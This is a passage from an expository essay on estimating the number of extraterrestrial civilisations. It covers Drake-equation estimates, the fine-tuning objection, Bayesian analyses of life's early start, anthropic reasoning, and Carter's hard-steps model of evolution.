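The estimate of 36 civilisations from Westby and Conselice rests on what they call the Astrobiological Copernican principle, that suitable planets develop technology in much the same time as Earth did. It uses the strong version, with its window of 4.5 to 5.5 billion years. The weak version allows technology at any time after 5 billion years. In both, they multiply the number of stars by the shares that meet each requirement, then by the signalling phase L divided by the time τ in which technology could have appeared:

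$$N = N_* \times f_{age} \times f_{planet} \times f_{metals} \times \frac{L}{\tau}$$

The figures below set L at 100 years and require at least the Sun's share of heavy elements.

| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the Galaxy | 250 billion | 250 billion |
| Share of the right age | 1.5% | 96.3% |
| Share with a rocky planet in the habitable zone | 19% | 19% |
| Share with enough heavy elements | 50% | 50% |
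| Suitable planets | 355 million | 23 billion |
| Time in which technology could have appeared (τ) | 1 billion years | 4.8 billion years |
| Civilisations signalling now | 36 (4 to about 210) | 475 (about 60 to 2,200) |
| Greatest expected distance to the nearest | 17,000 light years | 4,600 light years |

In the strong case, the distance could be anywhere from 7,000 to about 50,000 light years. If stars need only a tenth of the Sun's heavy elements, the totals rise to 69 and 928.

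The distance also depends on L, because longer-lived civilisations are more numerous and therefore closer together. In the strong case, civilisations that last about 3,060 years would be about 3,060 light years from their nearest neighbours. A signal could just reach one before its senders disappeared, and a reply would take as long again. If civilisations lasted a million years, the nearest would be between 20 and 300 light years away.

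Assuming that technology appears at Earth's age makes a large difference to the estimate, because most of the Galaxy's stars are much older than the Sun. Only about 1.5 per cent are in the strong version's billion-year window. Stars older than 5 billion years make up 96 per cent, and few can be older than 13 billion, so each billion-year band between those ages holds about 12 per cent on average. If technology typically appeared in one of those later bands, the same formula would give nearly 300 civilisations instead of 36. An earlier date matters less, because each billion-year band between 3 and 5 billion years holds about 1.2 per cent of stars, which would give about 28 civilisations.

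If every suitable planet produces technology, then in the weak case 23 billion planets, or about one for every 11 stars, would already have had a technological species. That is close to the total that Crawford regards as incompatible with the lack of visitors.

Another weakness of the estimate is that most of the suitable planets orbit red dwarfs, whose flares may strip away the atmospheres of nearby planets. Excluding red dwarfs lowers the estimate from 36 to about 9.

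Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, object to the Copernican reasoning. Before anyone had observed another planet, they point out, the same principle would have wrongly suggested that liquid water is typical of planetary surfaces. Life like ours needs water, so we could only have found ourselves on a planet that has it. Neptune-sized planets, by contrast, seem not to have significantly influenced our existence, so their presence in the Solar System was a fair clue that they are common, and surveys have found that they are. Technology is like water in this respect, because nobody on a planet without it could ask how common it is.

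### How improbable technology would have to be

Frank and Sullivan (2015), in *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, avoid both Earth's timetable and the length of the signalling phase by changing the question. They ask how many technological species have ever existed, whether or not any survive. L then drops out of the Drake equation:

$$A = N_{planets} \times f_{bt}$$

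A is the number of technological species that have ever arisen, and f_bt is the chance that a planet in a star's habitable zone produces one. Astronomers can now estimate the number of habitable-zone planets. If the observable universe has 2 × 10²² stars and one such planet for every five stars, it has 4 × 10²¹ of them. If humanity is the only case expected, A is 1 and f_bt is 1 / (4 × 10²¹), or 2.5 × 10⁻²².

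Frank and Sullivan also use a stricter standard, A = 0.01, at which a technological species would appear only once in 100 runs of the universe's history. This lowers the threshold to 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴. For the roughly 60 billion such planets in the Milky Way alone, the threshold for A = 1 is one in 60 billion.

Mayr's "improbability of astronomic dimensions" can be judged against these thresholds. Five of his improbable conditions, numbers 3 to 7, concern whether a technological species arises. If each had a chance of one in 100, the combined chance would be one in 10 billion. About six technological species would have arisen in the Milky Way over its history, and about 400 billion in the observable universe. At one in 1,000 each, we would probably be the only case in the Galaxy, but about 4 million would still have arisen elsewhere in the observable universe.

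The result does not show that others have existed. Frank and Sullivan measured the number of planets but not f_bt, and nobody has shown that f_bt is above the threshold. Kipping and Lewis think it could be far below. They cite an estimate of about 10⁻⁷⁷ for the chance that amino acids spontaneously form a protein. That figure has little bearing on the origin of life if life began with something simpler, but it shows that 10⁻²⁴ is not a natural lower limit. Even if others have existed, they may have died out billions of years ago or lived in galaxies too far away for any exchange.

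Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, try to supply the missing lower limit by counting humanity as a data point. They consider the expected number n of civilisations active now in the observable universe. If civilisations arise at random, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - e^{-n}$$

For this chance to be at least 5 per cent, n must be above 0.051, so they reject smaller values at the 95 per cent level. They then calculate the chance that there is a second civilisation, given that there is one, and the result depends heavily on n. It is 42 per cent if n is 1, which they consider the most straightforward estimate from a single case, but only 2.5 per cent at their lower limit of 0.051.

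Baak and Snoek acknowledge that philosophers and statisticians dispute whether our own existence can count as evidence in this way. Kipping and Lewis give a reason to doubt that it can. The universe appears to extend far beyond the part we can observe, so most regions as large as ours could be empty, and we would still find ourselves in one that is inhabited.

### The fine-tuning objection

Kipping and Lewis' main argument is that civilisations are unlikely to be moderately common. They divide the Galaxy into "seats", which can be planets, star systems or volumes of space. On average, each empty seat gains a civilisation at a birth rate λ_B, and each occupied seat loses its civilisation at a death rate λ_D. In the long run, births balance deaths. If N_T is the total number of seats and N_O the number occupied, then

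$$(N_T - N_O)\lambda_B = N_O\lambda_D$$

Writing λ for the ratio λ_B/λ_D and F for the occupied fraction N_O/N_T, this becomes

$$F = \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

If λ is 1, half the seats are occupied. The share rises to 99.9 per cent if λ is 1,000 and falls to about 0.1 per cent if λ is one in 1,000. If an empty planet takes 4.5 billion years on average to produce a civilisation that lasts 100 years, F is almost exactly Earth's signalling fraction.

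Kipping and Lewis rule out values of F near 1, because astronomers see no sign of a crowded Galaxy and Earth had no technological species for most of its history. Radio searches have covered about 1,000 to 10,000 targets each. For one of them to succeed, F must be well above one in 10,000, since not every civilisation would be sending the right signal at the right time. An optimist therefore needs λ to fall between roughly 10⁻⁴ and 1. But nothing known about birth and death rates prevents λ from being far lower. A λ of 10⁻¹⁰ would mean about ten civilisations among the Galaxy's 100 billion stars, and a λ of 10⁻³⁰ would mean a 10⁻¹⁹ chance that there is even one.

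Kipping and Lewis support this with a thought experiment by the physicist Edwin Jaynes. Someone tries to dissolve an unknown compound in a long row of beakers of water. We should expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or almost none, because an even split would require the conditions in the room to be exactly at the threshold for dissolving. Kipping and Lewis show that the formula gives the same pattern if every order of magnitude of λ is equally likely, with most of the probability close to F = 0 or F = 1.

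The objection's strength depends on how low λ might go. Suppose λ cannot exceed 1 and every order of magnitude between 1 and its lowest possible value is equally likely. If that lowest value is 10⁻¹⁰, the optimists' range covers four of the ten orders of magnitude, so λ has a 40 per cent chance of falling within it, which hardly requires fine-tuning. If the lowest value is 10⁻³⁰, the chance is 13 per cent, and if it is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, 4 per cent. Nobody knows the lower limit, and Kipping and Lewis doubt that anything short of a detection could establish one.

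The objection also concerns whether present searches will succeed, and they could fail even if other civilisations exist. If F were one in 100 million, a search of 10,000 stars would almost certainly fail, but a Galaxy with 10 billion suitable planets would contain 100 civilisations.

Kipping and Lewis consider two ways their pessimism about civilisations could be mistaken. The births and deaths of civilisations may not yet balance, for example because one is still spreading through the Galaxy. Such an expansion would take less than about a billion years, though, so it would be a coincidence for us to live during one. Alternatively, most of the universe may already be full, and we may have arisen in a region that expanding civilisations have not reached. Kipping and Lewis are not pessimistic about life in general, because observations so far do not rule out simple life on nearly every suitable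 planet.

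## The case that one planet's history shows little either way

Mayr and Sagan disagreed about what Earth's history shows, but both treated Earth as a sample from which we can learn about other planets. Other writers, mostly astronomers and statisticians, think the observation selection effect leaves little to learn from this sample. After allowing for the bias, they find that Earth's record fits a Galaxy full of civilisations nearly as well as an otherwise empty one.

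### What our own existence can tell us

Suppose that technology arises on a suitable planet with some unknown probability p. People can ask about p only on planets where technology has arisen, so anyone who examines their own planet will find one success in one trial, whether p is one in two or one in a billion. Estimating p this way is like estimating the odds of a lottery by asking its winners whether they won. Brewer (2008) notes in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* that if only one planet had intelligent life, we would find ourselves on it.

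Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change our minds about two hypotheses, A and B:

$$\text{odds afterwards} = \text{odds beforehand} \times \frac{P(\text{observation if A is true})}{P(\text{observation if B is true})}$$

The fraction on the right is the Bayes factor. Suppose hypothesis A puts p at one in 2, hypothesis B puts it at one in a billion, and we initially think them equally likely. With Frank and Sullivan's 4 × 10²¹ habitable-zone planets in the observable universe, A implies about 2 × 10²¹ technological species and B about 4 trillion. Under both hypotheses, at least one such species is practically certain to exist, and every one that exists sees one success on its own planet. The Bayes factor is therefore 1, and the odds stay even.

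The argument that one success in one trial rules out any p below 5 per cent would be sound if someone had picked Earth from a catalogue of young planets 4.5 billion years ago and then waited to see what happened. It is mistaken because Earth was not chosen that way.

Our existence does count against values of p so low that we should expect nobody anywhere. If p were 10⁻³⁰, the chance of even one technological species among 4 × 10²¹ planets would be about 4 in a billion. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, derive the general rule. For N suitable planets, the probability of our evidence is proportional to the chance of at least one success:

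$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

This is close to 1 whenever p is well above 1/N, and below that it falls in proportion to p. Our existence therefore sets a soft lower limit on p near 1/N but gives almost no information about where p lies above it. If the universe extends far beyond the part we can observe, N is larger and the limit is lower still.

### What the dates add

The timing of events such as the origin of life might tell us more, because it can differ from one inhabited planet to another. Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable, which Sagan and many others have taken as a sign that life begins easily.

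But the selection effect also applies to when life began. Suppose evolution always needs about 3.5 billion years to get from the first microbes to a species that wonders about the origin of life. Among planets 4.5 billion years old, only those where life began in the first billion years would have such a species. Every one of these species would find that life had begun early on its planet, even if life hardly ever begins.

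Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, calculated how much evidence remains. They assumed that life arises on an Earth-like planet at a constant but unknown rate, λ. Let a be the longest time life can have taken to appear here, and b the time within which it had to appear for people to exist by now. The probability that life appeared within a, given that it appeared within b, is

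$$\frac{1 - e^{-\lambda a}}{1 - e^{-\lambda b}}$$

If λ is high, this probability is close to 1, because life nearly always starts early. If λ is very low, it is close to a/b, because a single rare event is equally likely to happen at any time in the period. The early start of life can therefore favour a high rate over a very low one by a factor of at most about b/a.

In Spiegel and Turner's optimistic case, life appeared within 200 million years when it had 3 billion years to do so, a factor of 15. In a conservative case, life took up to 800 million years and had to appear within 900 million, a factor of only 1.1. A factor of 300 would require life to have appeared within 10 million years, for which there is no direct evidence. Spiegel and Turner follow a convention that treats a factor below 10 as no strong reason to prefer one hypothesis over another.

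With evidence this weak, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior, meaning the probabilities assigned before looking at the evidence. Spiegel and Turner tried three:

- **Every rate equally likely**, from zero to 1,000 origins of life per billion years. This sounds neutral, but it gives only a 0.1 per cent chance to rates below one per billion years, so it has practically decided in advance that life is common.
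- **Every average waiting time equally likely**, which for the same sort of reason decides in advance that life is rare.
- **Every order of magnitude of the rate equally likely**, which they thought best expressed ignorance.

The evidence hardly changed the first two priors. With the third, and a lowest possible rate of one origin of life per trillion years, the optimistic case left a 12 per cent chance that the rate is below one per billion years. That figure depends on the lower limit, which nobody knows. If we reduce the limit to 10⁻²² per billion years, roughly one origin of life in the observable universe, the same formula gives a chance of more than a third.

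In 2002 Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded from the early start of life on Earth that the chance of life arising on an Earth-like planet is above 13 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Spiegel and Turner showed that most of this conclusion came from the method's implicit prior, which treated all values of this chance as equally likely.

Spiegel and Turner had to assume how long intelligence takes to evolve. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, estimated the rate at which intelligence evolves together with the rate at which life begins. In his model, life must begin and then evolve intelligence within a window of 5.3 billion years. The window opened 4.4 billion years ago, when Earth had oceans, and closes in 0.9 billion years, when falling carbon dioxide will kill off plants.

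If both steps are slow, the planets that manage both within the window will have done so at more or less random dates, and the origin of life is simply the earlier of the two. The earlier of two random dates is about twice as likely as a single random date to fall close to the start. So if t is the time by which we have evidence of life and T is the length of the window, the chance of such early evidence is about 2t/T when life is slow to begin. When life begins quickly, the chance is 1. The odds in favour of a fast start are therefore

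$$\frac{T}{2t}$$

When t is 304 million years, this gives odds of 8.7. The odds rise if intelligence evolves faster than the model assumes, so Kipping could present them as a minimum however fast intelligence evolves.

The answer then depends on which traces of early life we accept. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) gives the most recent answer, using a new estimate of when the last universal common ancestor lived. That ancestor is the organism or population from which everything now alive descends.

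| Evidence | Age in billions of years | Time after oceans formed | Odds for a fast start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossils from Western Australia | 3.465 | 939 million years | 2.8 to 1 |
| Layered microbial mounds from Greenland | 3.7 | 700 million years | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in a zircon crystal (disputed) | 4.1 | 300 million years | 8.7 to 1 |
| Last universal common ancestor, dated from genes | 4.2 | 200 million years | 13 to 1 |

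Only the last passes the conventional threshold of 10 to 1 for strong evidence. Kipping found that it stays above 10 to 1 for any plausible lifespan of the biosphere, even if some unknown civilisation arose as early as the Cambrian, 535 million years ago. The uncertainty in the ancestor's date gives a range of 9.9 to 18.4, so the low end falls just short of the threshold.

He cautioned that the date may turn out to be wrong and that planets with early Earth's conditions may be rare. The odds of 13 to 1 also apply only to someone who began by thinking fast and slow starts equally likely. Spiegel and Turner's widest range runs from 10⁻²² to 1,000 origins per billion years, with 22 orders of magnitude below one per billion years and 3 above it. Someone who spreads their belief evenly over those orders of magnitude begins at about 7 to 1 against a fast start, and the new evidence moves them to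 a little under 2 to 1 in favour.

The arguments so far concern the origin of life. For intelligence, Kipping (2020) ruled out a typically fast process, since it took about 4 billion years on Earth. He then compared slow evolution, with a typical wait much longer than Earth's, against an average over all possible rates. The odds favoured slow evolution by only about 3 to 2. Spiegel and Turner had noted in a footnote that the late appearance of radio is a weak sign that radio is rare. The physicist Brandon Carter had drawn a much stronger conclusion by comparing the same delay with the lifetime of the Sun.

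Kipping's formula and the one Brewer published in 2008 look inconsistent because they use different parts of the evidence, as Brewer and colleagues show. Brewer's takes the present date as given and uses only how early in Earth's past life began. Kipping's also uses the fact that we are here now and not later in the window. If life began after 500 million years and the window is 10 billion years long, the best-fitting rate makes the evidence 3.3 times as probable as a very low rate does on Brewer's formula, and 7.4 times as probable on a simplified version of Kipping's. Neither ratio is large enough to rule out very rare life.

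A second, independent origin of life would be much better evidence, whether found on Mars, on a planet of another star or among unfamiliar microbes on Earth. Spiegel and Turner point out that we could only have found ourselves on a planet with life, but our existence did not require life to have arisen a second time.

### Why an average can mislead

If we are unsure of a factor in the Drake equation by many orders of magnitude, using a single best guess for it can give a very misleading answer. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord based *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) on this point. *SSC Journal Club*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, illustrates it with a coin flip. Suppose God makes 10 billion alien civilisations if the coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is 5 billion, but an empty sky would just mean that the coin had landed tails, so there would be no paradox.

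Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's toy example multiplies nine factors to give the chance that a star has a civilisation. If each factor is exactly 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, and a Galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations. The probability that it has none is around 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If we know only that each factor is between 0 and 0.2, with all values equally likely, the average number of civilisations is still 100, but the probability of an empty Galaxy is 21 per cent. A few combinations of factors give very many civilisations, which raises the average, while the median is only about nine.

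For the real calculation, they gave each factor of the Drake equation a range based on the scientific literature. They then drew a random value from each range, multiplied the values together, and repeated this many times. For every factor except f_l, they treated each order of magnitude in the range as equally likely.

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| R, stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| f_p, fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
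| n_e, suitable planets for each of those stars | 0.1 to 1 |
| f_i, fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| f_c, fraction of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| L, length of the signalling phase | 100 to 10 billion years |

For f_l, the fraction of suitable planets on which life arises, they began from the average number of times life would start on such a planet. Their distribution for this number is centred on 1 but very wide, with a quarter of the probability below 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ and a quarter above 4 × 10¹⁴. In practice, life then starts on either nearly every suitable planet or almost none, the pattern Kipping and Lewis expect from Jaynes's beakers.

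Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's results had an average of 27 million civilisations in the Galaxy and a median of 0.32. They put the probability that we are alone at 52 per cent for the Galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe, where "alone" means that N, the expected number of civilisations, is below one. Another version, based on other researchers' published guesses, gave about a one in three chance that we are alone in the Galaxy. Multiplying best guesses from the same literature had given a chance of less than one in 10³³.

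The lesson about averages is sound, and few critics dispute it. Critics object mainly to the inputs, above all f_l. Lumina, a company that makes modelling software, rebuilt the model and judged the range for f_l implausibly wide. It also had trouble reproducing the figures. The paper describes two ways of modelling f_l without making clear which produced which result. Lumina's versions of these two methods gave a 48 per cent and an 84 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy.

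Most of the published 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy comes from f_l, the fraction of suitable planets on which life starts. The other factors, at their middle values, multiply to about 3,000 civilisations, so N usually falls below one if life starts on fewer than about one suitable planet in 3,000. The published distribution gives that a probability of 44 per cent because it is centred on 1 and very wide. Nothing we know about the origin of life fixes the centre there. Moving the centre down to 10⁻²⁰, a shift of less than one standard deviation, would raise the chance that we are alone to nearly 80 per cent.

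Another objection is that widening the range of a fraction whose typical value is near 1 can only push estimates down, because a fraction cannot be more than 1 but can be as small as we like. This gives odd results when the uncertainty is about extra routes to life, such as genetic systems unlike ours. An extra route can only add to the chance of life, but a model that treats it as more uncertainty about that chance may give a lower typical value. The width of the range is also a matter of taste. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016), by Brian Lacki, describes a prior that covers some 10¹²² orders of magnitude, to suit far greater ignorance than Sandberg, Drexler and Ord allowed.

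Under milder assumptions, the conclusion about the Galaxy still holds, but less strongly. Lumina found a 17 per cent chance that we are alone if life starts on exactly 16 per cent of suitable planets, and 23 per cent if the fraction is uncertain but probably below a quarter. Even if life starts on every suitable planet, the chance is about 10 per cent, because intelligence may be rare and signalling phases may be short.

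The conclusion about the observable universe does not hold under them. If life were certain and every other factor took the lowest value in its range, galaxies like ours would average 10⁻⁵ civilisations each, or about a million across 100 billion such galaxies. The 38 per cent therefore depends entirely on the possibility that life is extremely rare. Finding a second origin of life would make such rarity much less likely. When Lumina assumed that microbes had been found on Saturn's moon Titan, and tripled the number of habitable places to include moons, the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy fell from 48 to under 7 per cent.

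### Does our existence favour a crowded universe?

So far, we have treated our existence only as evidence that somebody exists. Some philosophers think it is much stronger evidence. According to the self-indication assumption (SIA), we should reason as though we were a random draw from all the observers who might have existed, so a hypothesis gains probability in proportion to the number of observers it implies. The rival self-sampling assumption (SSA) treats us as a random draw from the observers who actually exist, and does not favour a hypothesis merely because it implies more observers.

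The dispute is partly about what our evidence is. If our evidence is that a technological species exists somewhere, it is equally likely whether p is one in two or one in a billion. If our evidence is that this species exists on this planet, then Earth had only one chance to produce us, and the higher value of p makes the evidence 500 million times as likely. The table starts with three equally probable values of p and assumes there are 4 × 10²¹ suitable planets and no others.

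| p | Expected technological species | Probability if the evidence is that somebody exists | Probability under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 × 10²¹ | 50% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 4 trillion | 50% | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 10³⁰ | 4 in a billion | 2 in a billion | 2 in 10³⁰ |

Weighting possible universes by their number of civilisations greatly changes the result of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord. A commenter on Slate Star Codex imagined that 50 per cent of possible universes with any life have one technological civilisation, 40 per cent have ten, 9 per cent have a thousand and 1 per cent have a million. With this weighting, the chance of being alone drops from 50 per cent to about one in 20,000. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's own distribution has an average of 27 million civilisations, so weighting it the same way cuts their 52 per cent chance of being alone in the Galaxy to less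 than one in 50 million.

That count includes the members of very old civilisations, whose circumstances are nothing like ours. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) uses a narrower form of SIA, which counts only observers with the same information as us. A civilisation then gets no extra weight for lasting a long time after reaching our stage. With Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's inputs, the chance that we are alone would still be at most about 1 per cent, before we account for the silence of the sky.

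SIA's supporters can say that they are simply using all their evidence, as statisticians normally should. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, reaches SIA this way. A particular person's memories are extremely unlikely to occur on any one planet, so they are more likely to occur somewhere if more planets have people on them. Olson also likes that this reasoning does not need a reference class, whereas SSA requires us to decide which observers we might have been.

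The usual objection concerns a "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists have two theories that fit all their data, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Before they can run the experiment that would decide between them, the philosopher announces that the theory with more observers is almost certainly true. Brewer and colleagues give an astronomical version with a woman called Alice, who has spent her whole life in a jail cell and has never looked through a telescope. She treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, both for the chance that life arises on a planet and for the chance that life leads to conscious observers. If she then considers only the fact that someone with her exact memories exists, she becomes 99.9 per cent sure that life starts on more than one suitable planet in a thousand.

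They think this conclusion is unreasonable, and avoid it by adding a step. Suppose the universe has M observers and each has a tiny chance ε of being exactly like Alice. The probability that Alice exists is then about εM. The probability that Alice is the one doing the reasoning, out of all M observers, is 1/M. Multiplying the two gives

$$\varepsilon M \times \frac{1}{M} = \varepsilon$$

The number of observers cancels, as long as there is at least one. Someone who accepts SIA could reply that nobody picked Alice out of a crowd, so there is no reason to multiply by 1/M. Brewer and colleagues answer that multiplying by 1/M does not require any actual picking, and only expresses that we could not have predicted which of the observers we would be.

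SSA also has problems. Depending on the reference class, it can favour hypotheses with fewer observers, and it is the basis of the doomsday argument, which predicts a limited future for humanity from the number of people born so far. SIA favours hypotheses with more observers, which cancels this effect and is one reason for its appeal. Ćirković examined several arguments for SIA in *Is Many Likelier than Few?* and found them flawed or, at best, inconclusive. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect the conclusions if the class is large enough to include everyone the question is about.

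SIA also favours some strange hypotheses. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) develops the idea that advanced civilisations are lying dormant until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. If they are saving their resources for an enormous population later, the universe will have far more observers than if they had used everything up early, so SIA favours the idea.

SIA does not make the estimate rise without limit, because our evidence includes an apparently untouched Galaxy. Olson considered civilisations that spread between galaxies at a fixed speed v, written as a fraction of the speed of light. SIA gives more weight to universes where these civilisations are common, but if they were too common, one of them would have taken over our Galaxy before we evolved. With both effects included, the probability that at least one is visible to us somewhere in the sky is

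$$1 - v^3$$

If civilisations spread at half the speed of light, 87.5 per cent of those whose light has reached us would not yet have arrived themselves. At nine tenths of the speed of light, the figure is 27 per cent. The faster they spread, the fewer we can expect to see, because more of those whose light has reached us would already be here.

Without such expansion, SIA favours a crowded universe, which makes the silence harder to explain. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) describes this as a version of the Fermi paradox that SIA creates. Anyone who accepts SIA then needs something that limits the number of observers, and the paper proposes that expanding civilisations do this by taking over places where others would have evolved.

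## Does the late arrival of technology mean that it was improbable?

Technology appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and the brightening Sun will probably make the land uninhabitable for plants and animals in another 1 to 2 billion. Brandon Carter thought it suspicious that so much of the available time had passed before humans appeared, and concluded that observers like us evolve on very few planets. His defenders and critics agree on most of the dates but disagree about why technology took so long to appear.

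### Carter's coincidence

Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, compared three lengths of time:

- The available time is the Sun's lifetime as a stable star, about 10 billion years.
- The observed time is how long evolution took to produce observers on Earth, nearly 5 billion years.
- The typical time is the average that evolution would need on a planet like Earth if its star never died. Nobody knows how long this is.

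The typical time for technology to evolve depends on mutation and natural selection, while the available time depends on how fast the Sun burns its hydrogen. Carter saw no reason for the two to be similar, so the typical time is probably either much shorter or much longer than the available time. For example, if every order of magnitude between a million years and 10²⁰ years were equally likely, the typical time would have a 4 per cent chance of falling within a factor of two of 10 billion years.

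If observers typically took much less time to evolve than the Sun's lifetime, they should have appeared while Earth was young, and Carter found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for a long delay. That leaves a typical time much longer than the Sun's lifetime, so most stars would burn out before observers evolved. On the few planets where observers did appear, they would have to do so before their star died, and a rare event is as likely to happen late in that period as early. Such observers would usually find that evolution had taken a good part of their star's lifetime, as we do.

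The date of our arrival supports only part of this argument. Suppose that observers arise through a single random event, which has to happen within a window of 5.5 billion years. An arrival after 4.5 billion years is then about 740 times as probable if the event's typical time is very long as if it is half a billion years. The ratio falls to 16 for a typical time of a billion years, and to 1.6 for one of 4.5 billion. The date is therefore strong evidence against a quick process, but it barely distinguishes a moderately slow process from one that takes trillions of years. Carter set the moderate case aside because it would be a coincidence, which is a separate reason from the date.

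P. A. Wilson objected in 1994 that we cannot estimate an average from one case. *How Special Is the Solar System?* (Livio 2018) repeats the point and adds that we do not understand all the biological processes that lead to intelligence. Wilson also thought that we could not rule out a typical time much shorter than the Sun's life. This claim is too strong if evolution could start at once and ran at a steady rate, as the odds of 740 to 1 show, but it is reasonable if something delayed evolution, a possibility that later critics have developed.

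### The hard-steps rule

Carter supposed that the path to intelligence included one or more hard steps. A hard step is an evolutionary transition that observers depend on and that takes much longer, on average, than the planet stays habitable. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, gives the example of rolling two sixes in a row, which is easy in hundreds of rolls but hard in a dozen.

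Let λ₁ be the small chance per billion years that a hard step happens. The chance that it has happened by time t is then roughly λ₁t. Now add another step, with a chance of λ₂ per billion years, that cannot happen until the earlier one has. If the earlier step happens at time s, the later one has only t − s left, so its chance is about λ₂(t − s). Adding this up over every possible s gives λ₁λ₂t²/2. Each extra step raises the power of t by one, so for n steps

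$$P(t) \approx \frac{\lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_n \, t^n}{n!}$$

Since we exist, all n steps must have happened before the window closed at some time T. Dividing P(t) by P(T) gives the chance that they had finished by time t, given that they finished in time at all:

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

The λs cancel, so the difficulty of the steps makes no difference to their timing. The result is the same as if we scattered n dates at random over the window and looked for the latest. Random dates cut a window into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, so the average time left after the last step is

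$$\frac{T}{n+1}$$

The best estimate of n is the time elapsed divided by the time remaining. For Earth, 4.5 billion years have passed, so n is 4.5 if 1.0 billion years remain and about 3.5 if 1.3 billion remain.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that cancer researchers have used the same model since 1953. A cell usually needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous, and each would take far longer than a lifetime to occur in a given cell. About 40 per cent of people still develop cancer because the body has some 30 trillion cells, and the timing of cancer follows the power law that the model predicts. Researchers can check this rule against many cancer patients but only one planet, Earth.

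A single case gives only a very rough estimate of n, the number of hard steps. If a billion years remain, five hard steps fit best, but they make our date only 2.2 times as probable as a single hard step does. Hanson and colleagues apply the rule at both ends of Earth's history and get inconsistent answers. They get 3.9 steps from the 1.1 billion years they think remain, and 12.5 from the roughly 0.4 billion years before life appeared.

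Even if we knew n exactly, we would not know how rare observers are, because they would see the same timing whether the average wait for each hard step was ten times as long as the window or 1,000 times as long. Suppose there were four hard steps. With waits ten times as long as the window, about one planet in 250,000 would complete all four in time, or about 40,000 of the 10 billion Earth-like planets that the Galaxy may hold. With waits 1,000 times as long, only one planet in 24 trillion would complete them, and we would almost certainly be alone in the Galaxy.

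### From two steps to six

In 1983 Carter thought that Earth would stay habitable until the Sun ran out of fuel, about 5 billion years from now. This implied about one hard step. Carter allowed two, the origin of the genetic code and the final development of the human brain, and rejected three or more because so much time was left. That rejection was not very secure, because even with three hard steps there is a one in eight chance of having at least half the habitable period left.

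By 2007 climate studies had cut the remaining time to about a billion years, and Carter raised the number of hard steps to between four and eight. The best fit was five if we evolved entirely on Earth, or six if life began on Mars and travelled here. For the six-step version he chose the origin of life, photosynthetic bacteria (about 3.5 billion years ago), cells with a nucleus (1.8 to 2.5 billion), sexual reproduction (1.2 billion), large animals (0.6 billion) and civilisation. The gaps between the dated steps average about 0.8 billion years, close to the 0.86 billion that the rule predicts for six steps in 6 billion years.

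This match is less impressive than it looks, because the rule predicts equal gaps only on average. In any one history the gaps should vary widely, typically by about 85 per cent of their average length if there are five steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) reports that the gaps for the five most popular candidates average 0.84 billion years and vary by only 0.2 to 0.4 billion. That is more regular than chance would usually produce, perhaps because people who list major events in Earth's history tend to choose well-spaced ones. Some authors also use even spacing as a criterion for choosing hard steps, so it cannot then count as evidence for them.

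### How long Earth will stay habitable

The estimate of n also depends on how long plants will survive. As the Sun brightens, warmer rain will dissolve silicate rocks faster, which will remove more carbon dioxide from the air. Plants will eventually have too little carbon dioxide to grow, and the land animals that depend on them will die out too.

*Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) lists estimates from 1992 to 2023 that land plants will survive for another 0.5 to 1.3 billion years. Most of these models assumed that rock weathers much faster as temperature rises, but newer data suggest a much weaker response. With this weaker response, carbon dioxide in the paper's model falls more slowly and rises again for a time, and plants survive for another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years until heat kills them.

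Part of the extension comes from assuming that plants can tolerate harsher conditions. Graham and colleagues assumed that plants could grow in air with as little as 2.9 parts per million of carbon dioxide, where most earlier models required 10. They also raised the highest tolerable temperature from 50 to 65 °C. The evidence for 65 °C is a grass that stays healthy in hot ground near geothermal springs with the help of a fungus that carries a virus. Their range of results, 0.5 to 1.86 billion years, still includes the older estimates.

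Later work mostly supports the longer figure. Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, found that seafloor weathering could shorten the biosphere's future lifespan, but that more than a billion years remains likely. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional climate model and concluded that plants could last up to 1.8 billion more years, close to when Earth loses its oceans.

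| Time remaining (billions of years) | Basis | Best estimate of hard steps |
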